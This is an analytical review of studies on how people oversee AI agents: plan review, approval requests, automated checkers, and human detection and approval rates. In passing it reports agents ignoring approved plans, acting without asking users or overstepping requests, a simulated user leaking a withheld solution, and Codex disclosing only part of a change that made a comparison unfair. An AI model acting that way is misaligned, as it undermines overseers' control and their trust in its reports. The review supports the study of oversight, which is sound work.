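To measure what a person adds, Mozannar and colleagues replaced the person with two simulated users, each run by a language model. They tested agents running on GPT-4o on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web searches, files and calculations. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, which is stronger than GPT-4o on many of these tasks. The other ran on GPT-4o but had extra information about each task, including a solution plan written by a person.

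| Set-up | Tasks solved | How often the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | never |
| With the stronger model as user | 42.6% | in 4.3% of tasks |
| With the informed model as user | 51.9% | in 10% of tasks |

People solve about 92% of GAIA tasks. The simulated users closed part of the gap between the agent and people with few interruptions, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from reviewing plans. The users also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied an answer if it had none. The informed user raised the number of solved tasks from about 49 to 84, a gain of 35, but it also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29. If all of those answers were right, they could account for most of the gain. A run in which the simulated user only commented on the plan would have shown how much plan review contributed.

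The informed user had the solution and was instructed not to reveal it, but still revealed it in 6% of the tasks in which the agent gave a final answer.

Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can intervene whenever they like. That would hold if real users were at least as attentive and well informed as the simulated ones. But the simulated user has no other work to do, and few people have a written solution when they delegate a task. The score also counts correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often a reviewer would stop a harmful plan. Mozannar and colleagues' study with 12 real users was qualitative and didn't measure this either.

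### Does the agent follow the plan it receives?

Plan review is pointless if the approved text has no influence on the agent. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) tested whether plans influence agents on 160 customer-service and office tasks. In each task, the agent could start with either of two pieces of information, such as ratings or prices in a hotel search, and the order did not affect the underlying records. The researchers wrote two plans that differed only in which to read first, and compared both with a run that had no plan. With two wordings per task, two models and five runs for each, this gave 3,200 short runs. Each run ended when the agent first read either piece of information, or at an error or other stopping point.

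Let $p_A$ be the probability that the agent reads A first. The effect of switching the priority is

$$D_A = p_A(\text{plan A}) - p_A(\text{plan B}),$$

and the effect of having plan A at all is

$$R_A = p_A(\text{plan A}) - p_A(\text{no plan}).$$

In online-retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna read A first in 90.9% of runs with plan A, 84.9% with no plan, and 0.3% with plan B. Having plan A therefore changed the result by only 6 percentage points. Someone who removed the plan to see whether it mattered might conclude that the agent paid little attention to it. But switching the priority changed the result by 91 points. The difference between the two effects is

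$$D_A - R_A = p_A(\text{no plan}) - p_A(\text{plan B}),$$

which is large whenever the agent already prefers A. Li and colleagues call the mistaken conclusion the "default trap".

If an agent would have done the same things without an approved plan, the fact that its actions match the plan is no evidence that the plan controls it. A user can learn much more by changing a step to something the agent wouldn't otherwise do and checking whether it complies.

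In another experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the list of a customer's orders or reservations that the agent received. Without a plan, this often changed which record the agent looked at first. In the retail tasks, Luna's rate of choosing record A fell from 96.7% to zero. With a plan, the three models in this experiment followed the stated priority almost every time, whichever way the list was sorted. An approved plan can therefore determine a choice that would otherwise depend on the order of a list.

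The influence on the first reading didn't reliably improve the final result. In 1,080 complete runs on 40 tasks, the success rate with a plan ranged from 19.4 percentage points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one, depending on the model, type of task and plan. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash always followed the stated priority in airline tasks, but solved 30.8% of them without a plan and 30.8% or 33.3% with one. The uncertainty intervals for all the retail and airline comparisons included zero, so the results are compatible with a useful benefit or real harm. The largest drop came from a set of only 12 tasks.

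These results are about short instructions on what to read first. Models prepared the plans, no user approved them, and in the short runs the software stopped the agent before it could change any records. Following one priority at the start is also much easier than completing a whole sequence in order, which the agents in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* often failed to do. The two sets of results are compatible because a plan can determine an agent's first action and still predict its later actions poorly.

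### When the reviewer changes the plan

Liu and colleagues edited the plan for their software-repair agent as a human reviewer might. When they removed the instruction to reproduce the bug first, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced it anyway. When they moved the repair ahead of this step, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Deleting a step from a plan therefore doesn't reliably stop the agent from taking it. If the reviewer wants to rule out an action, a permission setting is safer than an edit.

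Edits can also make the result worse. On average, agents repaired fewer bugs with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Part of the drop came from malformed tool commands, which DeepSeek-R1 produced in 349 cases when the plan lacked the reproduction step. The effect may be smaller in newer models, but a user who shortens a plan to tidy it could still remove a check the agent relies on.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found similar evidence in ordinary software projects, where developers leave files of standing instructions for coding agents. It tested 2,053 instructions against changes that agents had made and found an average compliance of 59.8%. Agents followed many instructions every time and others never. A standing instruction isn't an approved plan, but an agent may fail to follow either. A reviewer would do better to find out which kinds of instruction the agent ignores, and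 enforce those in software, than to assume that each line has a 60% chance of being followed.

### Looking for what the plan leaves open

A clear plan can still omit the most important decision. Sun and colleagues added a review to Codex that looks for such omissions. After the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out, the software prompts it to check whether the plan settles the objective, the standard for judging results, and the changes the agent may make. If an important choice is still open, the agent asks the user before doing any work that depends on it. The agent does the review itself, and the user hears only about the gaps it finds.

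In one test, Codex had to choose the best setting for a program that sorts cases into two groups. One setting was 70% accurate and found every relevant case, while another was 80% accurate but found only a third of them. The plan mentioned both measures without ranking them. Without the review, Codex chose the more accurate setting and explained its assumption afterwards. With the review, it first asked the user which measure mattered more, and the user also chose accuracy. The user might have chosen differently for a medical test, where missing two thirds of the patients could be a disaster.

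Sun and colleagues' system also reviews departures from the plan, but it does so before the final report rather than when they happen. In a comparison of two search methods, the normal way of running the program failed, and Codex switched to a substitute that generated random numbers differently. This difference made the comparison unfair, but Codex disclosed only the switch. With the review, Codex found the problem, corrected the program and reran the test.

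There were five such cases, each run once with the review and once without, and only the choice of setting tested the review before execution. That is too little data to estimate an effect. The paper's benchmark does provide rates for a related task, in which a model reads a record of real coding work and decides whether it contains a choice that the user should check. Half of the 100 records did. With the paper's method for organising the evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the records that contained such a choice, but also 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16% respectively.

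False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. If 5 of every 100 records needed attention, GLM-5.3 would on average flag 2.7 of those 5 and 15.2 of the other 95, so about 85% of its questions to the user would be unnecessary. If a system asked again after every suspected departure, people could quickly learn to click through its questions.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

If an agent reads a web page before choosing its next step, the page can influence that choice. If the software fixes the steps first and a program then enforces them, the page can affect only the information that passes through those steps. Suppose the plan is to read three suppliers' price lists, put the prices in a table and save it. A price list can contain a wrong price, but it can't add a step that sends the table to someone. Anthropic uses a similar separation in the requests that Claude Code itself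 sends to the auto-mode classifier, leaving out the contents of files and web pages so that they can't influence the classifier directly. Fixing the plan makes the agent less flexible. If one supplier has moved its price list to a new address, the agent has to stop and ask, even though the solution is obvious. Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything also conflicts with the first step of the review loop, because the agent often needs to look around to make a good plan. Claude Code reads the project while planning, and Magentic-UI can search the web. The protection then applies only to material that the agent reads after the plan is final, unless everything it read earlier came from a trusted source.

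### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a plan takes time, so it isn't worth doing for every task. Let $p$ be the chance that the plan leads to a fault, $L$ the loss if it does, $d$ the share of those faults that the reviewer stops, and $c$ the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, the user always pays $c$ and still suffers the faults that get through, so the expected cost is $c + p(1-d)L$. The review pays if

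$$c + p(1-d)L < pL,$$

which simplifies to

$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

Suppose 2% of plans lead to a fault, each fault loses $500, and a review costs $2, or three minutes of work at $40 an hour. The expected loss without a review is $10 per plan, so the review pays only if the reviewer stops more than 20% of the faults. The fault rate $p$ and the detection rate $d$ have to refer to the same faults. If half of the faults arise only during execution, a reviewer who catches every fault visible in the plan still stops at most 50% of the total. A reviewer who notices 30% of the visible faults stops 15% of the total, so the $2 review saves only $1.50 on average.

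Reversibility changes $L$. If the user can undo nine faults in ten for $20 each and loses $500 only in the tenth, the average loss is

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 500 = 68 \text{ dollars}.$$

At a 2% fault rate, the expected loss per task is $1.36, so a $2 review can't pay for itself even if it catches every fault. If the fault is irreversible and costs $5,000, the review pays for itself once the reviewer stops more than 2% of the faults.

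The cost of a review, $c$, includes the cost of delay. If the agent waits half an hour for the user to return, and waiting costs $6 an hour, the original review costs $5 instead of $2. The reviewer then has to stop more than half of the faults to justify that cost. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of sound plans, at $10 each, that adds an average of about 49 cents per review.

The same calculation helps decide where to put a later check. Suppose the plan review stops 40% of the faults, which leaves an expected loss of $6 per task. One further request before an irreversible action costs 50 cents, so it is worthwhile if it stops more than about 8% of the remaining faults. Ten requests spread over the run would cost $5 and have to stop more than 83%, and the person is likely to read each one less carefully. A single check should therefore come as late as possible, once the details are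 known but while the action can still be prevented or easily undone. It can come after a purchase that the shop will cancel free of charge within an hour, but it has to come before an upload or a permanent deletion.

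## Experiments with human reviewers

Researchers can measure reviewers' detection rate by giving them faulty plans or actions and counting how many they stop. They also need to measure how often the reviewers reject sound work, because someone who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% but prevents any work from getting done.

Three sets of experiments are most directly relevant to the question. A team in Delft and Queensland had people judge plans, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington had people judge an agent's finished work, and Anthropic had people judge single commands.

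### Plans for everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) analysed the work of 248 people from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Each person did six tasks with an agent in a simulated environment: two currency transactions, a credit-card payment, a television repair, an alarm, a pair of flights and a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as paying a certain sum.

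The researchers varied how much control people had at each stage. Half of the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps of the plan, while the others could not change it. Separately, half could check each action and let it proceed, comment on it or replace it, while the agent carried out the whole plan by itself for the other half. The combinations made four groups of 60 to 64 people each.

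The plans for the currency, credit-card and repair tasks were faulty, and the other three were correct. For each plan, participants said whether they trusted its execution to produce the right outcome. Calibrated trust means trusting a plan when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong, and He and colleagues scored each answer accordingly:

$$CT_p = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person trusts a plan of quality 5, or distrusts one below 5} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

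Quality here is the researchers' own rating of the plan from 1 to 5.

The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Group averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the correct plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the faulty ones. A person who trusted every plan without reading it would score 1 on each correct plan and 0 on each faulty one, averaging exactly 0.50.

Participants in the two groups that couldn't edit the plans all judged the same ones, so their scores can be converted into rates of distrust. In the group where the agent ran by itself, participants distrusted 14% of the faulty plans and 13% of the correct ones. In the group that could check each action, the figures were 11% and 13%. In both groups, whether a plan was faulty made almost no difference to how often participants distrusted it.

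The scoring was harsh on people who trusted the credit-card plan. The researchers rated the plan below 5 because it had no step for looking up the full card number, but the agent still completed the task correctly in 78% of the runs without human involvement. People who trusted the plan to produce the right outcome were therefore usually right, but they scored zero. The currency plan is a clearer test because it always failed unless someone edited it. Of the people who couldn't edit it, 11% in one group and 20% in the other distrusted it.

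Participants also had no button for rejecting a plan they distrusted, though they earned a bonus of five pence for every high-quality plan and every correct result. The experiment therefore measured what people believed about a plan and what they did to it, but not how many would have stopped it.

### Why editing helped one plan and spoiled another

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan put both transactions under one main step. Because the software turned each main step into a single action, the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Checking each action didn't help, since participants could correct an action but couldn't add one that the plan had no step for. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step in two. Editing the plan raised execution accuracy from zero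 to 0.10 in one group and 0.13 in the other.

About nine people in ten therefore left the fault in place or failed to repair it, even though a tutorial had explained how the software treats main steps. The fault was easy to miss because the plan named both transactions and gave the right amounts. To find it, a reader had to consider how a program would translate the plan, which users of a real product would seldom know.

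The alarm plan was correct, so any edit that changed its meaning could only make it worse. The plan set an alarm for 7:30 on weekdays, cancelled Thursday's, and set a new one for Thursday at eight in the evening. Without editing, the agent succeeded in 95% of cases when it ran by itself and 89% when participants checked each action. With editing, those rates fell to 75% and 82%, respectively.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and together they used the delete button 394 times, more than the add and split buttons combined. Deletion probably caused much of the damage, because the agent took the details of an action from the smaller steps under each main step, and deleting a step removed everything beneath it. One participant complained of too much detail, and those smaller steps look like clutter to someone who feels that way. People who have just learned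 to use editing tools may also feel they should use them.

Whether editing helps overall depends on how many plans need it. Suppose a share $f$ of all plans is faulty. Let $a$ be the gain in success from editing a faulty plan and $b$ the loss from editing a correct one. Editing helps on balance if

$$f a > (1-f)\,b, \quad \text{or} \quad f > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The results for the currency and alarm tasks give $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.20$ when the agent ran by itself, so more than two thirds of the plans would have to be faulty for editing to help. When participants also checked each action, $a = 0.13$ and $b = 0.07$, and the threshold falls to 35%. These two tasks are the extremes of the six, and across all of them editing made no reliable difference to execution accuracy. Still, the better an agent plans, the more chances a reviewer has to spoil a good plan and the fewer to fix a bad one. A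 reviewer who can only reject a plan or ask a question about it avoids spoiling good plans.

Checking actions helped most in the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases by itself and in 22% to 23% when participants could intervene during execution. Even when they could intervene, most participants missed the error.

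The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Even with a high-quality plan, it produced a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it filled in a detail wrongly or failed to form a valid action. Those error rates are out of date, but the findings about people may still hold. He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the faulty plans because they were well organised and covered most of the request, and newer models write plans that look at least as good.

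### Checking an agent's finished work

The three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026) each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience with agents. They used Microsoft's prototype Magentic-UI.

In one study, participants supervised three agent tasks at the same time and could intervene at any time. The result was wrong in 16 of 31 attempts: one of nine to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

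Participants missed some of these errors and noticed others but let them pass. In the pizza order that went wrong, the agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two. In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it in six of the twelve attempts. Three people noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. The study had no comparison group in which the agent worked alone, so it doesn't show how many errors the participants prevented.

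The researchers then tested three shorter ways of presenting a trace:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes.
- **Citation** gave a short written justification, with links to the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification** listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, whether the agent had satisfied it, and what the agent had assumed along the way.

Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether the answer was correct. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with Flowchart, 52% with Citation and 65% with Specification. Specification also took the longest, about nine minutes for a wrong answer compared with five for Citation. These differences are weak evidence because there were at most 24 judgements of wrong answers per design, and each design had its own tasks, which may not have been equally hard. The reasons participants gave are more informative.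 Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and participants recognised wrong answers least often with Flowchart, which displays the process most prominently.

For the last study, the researchers combined the best features into a new display. It kept the full trace and added a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions, with each item linked to the place in the trace where the reader could check it. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the tasks had wrong answers.

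### What Hedges' g measures

The researchers reported the differences between the two displays as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. This makes it possible to compare effects measured in seconds with effects measured in points on a scale. For two separate sets of observations of equal size,

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{new}}^2 + s_{\text{old}}^2)/2}}, \qquad J \approx 1 - \frac{3}{4\,df - 1},$$

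where $\bar{x}$ is a mean, $s$ a standard deviation and $df$ the total number of observations minus two. The factor $J$ is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate an effect. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When participants correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took 270.8 seconds on average with the original display and 229.6 with the new one. The difference of 41.2 seconds is 0.67 of a standard deviation, or $g = -0.65$ after the correction, where the minus sign means that participants took less time with the new display.

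| Outcome | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy over all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new display made no meaningful difference to accuracy. The interval for time includes zero, so the display may have saved no time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The comparisons of time and confidence also leave out everyone who answered differently, which makes them less reliable than a comparison of all the judgements would be.

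The published averages imply that the new display didn't help participants catch any more errors, a starker result than the effect sizes suggest. Participants judged 24 wrong answers with each display and caught 13 both times. Their accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one. With the new display, they also felt more than a point surer about the 11 wrong answers they missed.

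The checklist may explain the added confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so it showed a green tick next to requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met. They suspect these ticks reassured people. A checklist based on an independent check of the facts might work better, but someone would have to build a program to do the checking.

### One dangerous command

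Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment on action approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving the dangerous command did no harm.

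The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining numbers follow:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had reviewed everything the checker let through, they would have stopped 6 of the remaining 116 commands. The combined detection rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

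Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed the same.

Chance can't explain results this lopsided. With 1,053 people, the 95% interval for the testers' rate runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%. The setting is a better reason for doubt, though it isn't obvious which way it biased the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a destructive command in somebody else's test environment wouldn't hurt them, so clicking "approve" may have been a sensible use of their time. They might read more carefully with their own project at stake. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and a developer with a deadline has reasons to hurry that a paid tester lacks.

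Each tester also saw only one planted command. A rate of 13.6% could mean that one person in seven reads every request and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one request in seven. An employer could deal with the first situation by choosing reviewers carefully, but not with the second. The researchers would have had to plant several commands per person to tell the two apart.

The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect a change in who was still reviewing. People who approve everything without reading get through requests quickly, so they could be over-represented among those who reached 50 requests. Comparing the same people early and late in the session would settle this.

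Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the checker refused safe commands in this experiment, which makes the 89% detection rate hard to judge. The choice of commands may also favour the checker, which Anthropic designed to stop recognisable kinds of destructive action. The experiment doesn't seem to have included cases like the branch deletion, where a command is dangerous only because of what the user meant.

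Anthropic published the figures in a post announcing that the checker would replace routine approval requests by default, and a low score for human reviewers helps to justify that change. Anthropic's interest in the result is a reason to want an independent repetition, though an outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions and the gap is so wide that moderate flaws wouldn't close it. In the same post, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people pay much more attention when the stakes are high, which the experiment didn't test.

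### Automation bias and approval fatigue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People may miss the signs of an error, or see them and still trust the system's judgement over their own. Both happened in the studies with Magentic-UI. The participant with the pizza order didn't notice that the browser contradicted the log. The participant who noticed that the agent was on an unofficial website still deferred to the agent.

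Approval fatigue can't explain much of what He and colleagues found, because it develops through repetition and their participants judged only six plans. The clearest evidence for it comes from the late part of Anthropic's sessions, but even there it accounts for only a small part of the failures. If all the testers had kept stopping commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 180 instead of 143 and still approved more than 870.

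*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines how software practitioners make permission decisions. It warns that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product shouldn't treat it as a sign that the user trusts the agent or wants it to do the same thing again without asking.

Even an alert, unbiased reviewer sometimes can't tell whether an action is safe. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval requests of existing agents and finds that most show a bare command on a single line, which gives the user less information than any other common format, including plans and previews of file changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run a Python set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any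 code in the script to run. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the reports. In 80, the agent had acted without prompting the user. Some users choose a setting that allows this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

Asking less often is a natural remedy for fatigue, but it doesn't help when the user can't understand the request, and it may not help with automation bias either.

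### An experiment in which people stopped more

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of those that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94% of the rest.

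Several features made the job easier than the one Anthropic's testers had. The requests described each action in plain language. There were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Participants had also first answered questions about spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which may have put them on their guard. The faults also differed. Buying unrequested travel insurance is presumptuous, but a user might reasonably welcome it.

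The number of people who objected depended heavily on the action. In the group that decided on everything, 79% refused to let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, while only 12% refused a helpful-looking but unauthorised call to the airport to confirm the flight.

Yan also tested two ways of asking less often. In one group, a model screened the actions first and allowed eight without asking. It sent the participant the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of those seven, quite possibly because the requests didn't mention that the model had flagged those actions.

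Participants in the other group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Requests fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but this group blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far. When such an action reached them as a request, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

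If fatigue were the main problem, fewer requests should have led to more refusals. Yan cautions that the approval rates aren't a fair comparison, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. The difference in blocking, which avoids this problem, was 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32). However, Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake.

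### Comparing the detection rates

| Experiment | What people judged | Faults caught | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, without editing | Six plans, three of them faulty | 11–14% | 13% |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, last study | Eight finished tasks, four of them wrong | 54% with either display | 8% with the original display, none with the new one |
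| Anthropic | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, deciding on every action | 18 actions, seven beyond the request | 60% | 6% |

In the table, "caught" can mean that a participant distrusted a plan, called an answer wrong, or refused an action. The participants and the faults also differed, so the table can't show whether plans are harder to check than commands.

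The experiments do suggest some of the conditions under which people review well. In the two with high rates, judging was the participants' whole job and a large share of the items were wrong. In Anthropic's experiment, the request interrupted other work and all but one of the prompts were presumably harmless, which is closer to everyday use of a good agent. He and colleagues' experiment shows that time and a high proportion of faulty plans aren't enough, because reviewers also have to be able to recognise the faults.

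This difference can determine whether a review is worth its cost. In the earlier example, a $2 review guards against an expected loss of $10 per plan. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the faults saves $1.36 per plan on average, which is less than the review costs, while one who catches 54% saves $5.40.

Reviewers' impressions are a poor substitute for measuring how often they catch errors. In He and colleagues' experiment, people with more control felt less confident and found the work more demanding, but their results were not reliably better or worse. With the new Magentic-UI display, people felt more confident but found no more errors. In Yan's experiment, participants in all three groups reported feeling strongly in control, including the group that let the most errors through.

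### Asking what a plan assumes

People who accept a plan because it looks reasonable might look at it again if they are asked a question about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 participants in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes users think about something before they can continue.

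Participants worked on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each, an AI system provided a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a fault: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. Participants first rated whether the output was ready to use. One group then had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked to proceed. Everyone then rated the output again.

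Identifying an assumption reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more demanding. Doing both exercises seemed to add no benefit and may have been counterproductive. Participants thought the question about a failing step was more helpful, which is another case of people misjudging what improves their reviews.

Participants answered these questions after the draft was written, so the experiment didn't test a stop before execution. The faults may have been easier to spot in the draft than they would have been in the plan alone. But the intervention takes little effort, and it suits plans, which tend to leave assumptions unstated. A user who had to say what "delete the old branches" assumes would at least have to think about which branches count as old. It isn't yet known whether this would work with coding agents, or on the hundredth plan a user reviews.

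### Experts with something at stake

None of these experiments tested experts reviewing high-stakes plans in their own work. The currency transactions were judged by crowdworkers handling simulated money. The people who worked with Magentic-UI knew about agents but mostly judged other people's questions. Anthropic's testers were professionals, but they worked on code that wasn't theirs. Experts in their own field know more and have more to lose, which should help. But they are also busy, and may have watched the agent get the same kind of task right hundreds of times.

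The closest evidence is a survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which asked software developers how they review what coding agents do. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. About a third of the respondents, 65 people, worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, these developers reported approving without close review more often than the others.

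This counts against the hope that expertise and high stakes alone will make people careful. The developers were describing their own habits, though, so this doesn't show how often they miss errors. Some may also approve actions quickly because they know that a colleague, a test or a locked-down environment will catch mistakes later.

An organisation that relies on expert review could measure its own experts' detection rate. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard whose timing and effectiveness need direct evaluation. For plan review, this could mean planting known faults in some of the plans that experts see during their normal work and using software to block any faulty plan they approve. To keep the faults rare, the organisation might plant a fault in one of every 50 plans. Estimating a detection rate near 50% to within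 ten percentage points would take about 100 planted faults, so the experts would have to review about 5,000 plans.

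## Records of how people review agents in daily use

Nobody plants faults in everyday work, so a company's logs can show how often people approve an agent's requests, but not how often they should have refused. The fullest figures come from Anthropic, which published them in August 2026 in the same post as its experiment with 1,053 testers.

### Requests, plans and settings

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action and reject 3%, but they reject 39% of its plans. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of requests. If both figures measure the same thing, the rejection rate for requests fell from 7% to 3% within months, but Anthropic doesn't explain in either post how it counted them. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have started making fewer unreasonable requests, or the users who rejected the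 most requests may have moved to a different mode.

Many users have set Claude Code to ask for permission less often. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets it run shell commands without asking. Such a rule can be narrow, covering only a code formatter, for example, but almost all of these users had gone further. About 5% of active users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Also, 62% had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

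The 97% figure covers only requests that reached a person. It excludes sessions with requests switched off and commands that a standing rule let through. Because of these settings, people check a much smaller share of the agent's actions than they otherwise would. Standing rules should also remove mainly routine commands, so a larger share of the remaining requests should be worth refusing. If approvals rose anyway, that is weak evidence that people were approving out of habit.

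Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

### Approval rate and detection rate

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading. Its experiment with testers supports that view, but the rate alone doesn't. Suppose users receive 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and refuse 300. The approval rate is 97%, whichever 300 they refuse:

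| Who answers the requests | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who catch every danger | 100 | 200 | 97% | 100% |
| People who detect as much as Anthropic's testers | about 14 | about 286 | 97% | 13.6% |
| People who refuse 3% at random | about 3 | about 297 | 97% | 3% |

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the share of safe requests that people refuse. The approval rate is then

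$$A = 1 - \pi d - (1-\pi) f.$$

With $\pi$ at 1%, raising the detection rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by one percentage point, and a small change in $f$ can hide that. A perfect reviewer would refuse only the 100 dangerous requests and approve the other 99%, which is more than Claude Code's users approve.

The approval rate limits the detection rate only when dangerous requests outnumber refusals. If 500 of 10,000 requests were dangerous and reviewers refused 300, they could stop at most 60% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic hasn't published the share of real requests that are dangerous.

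A high approval rate can count as a strength in an automated checker. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the checker that OpenAI built for its coding agent Codex. It approves 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely. They treat this rate as a measure of usability and test safety separately on artificial cases of an overeager agent. The checker stopped the agent in 90.3% of those cases.

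The same caution applies to the 39% of plans that users reject. If 10 of every 100 plans were faulty, at least 29 of the 39 rejected plans would be sound.

### Why people reject more plans than actions

Users reject plans thirteen times as often as they refuse actions. Plans and action requests differ in several other ways, so this ratio doesn't measure how much more carefully users review plans.

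Users may reject plans more often than they refuse individual requests because they see fewer plans and have less chance to tire of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each user message led to about ten actions on average, and one plan can cover many of those actions. If rarity explained the gap, users would refuse the first request of a session about as often as they reject a plan, and would reject fewer plans as they saw more of them. The tester experiment is evidence against rarity as the main explanation, because even early in a session people stopped only about 17% of plainly dangerous commands.

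Plans are also easier to read than requests, because a plan is usually in ordinary language, while a request may show one line of code. Anthropic could test how much this matters by describing the same commands in plain words to a random half of users and comparing how often each half refused them.

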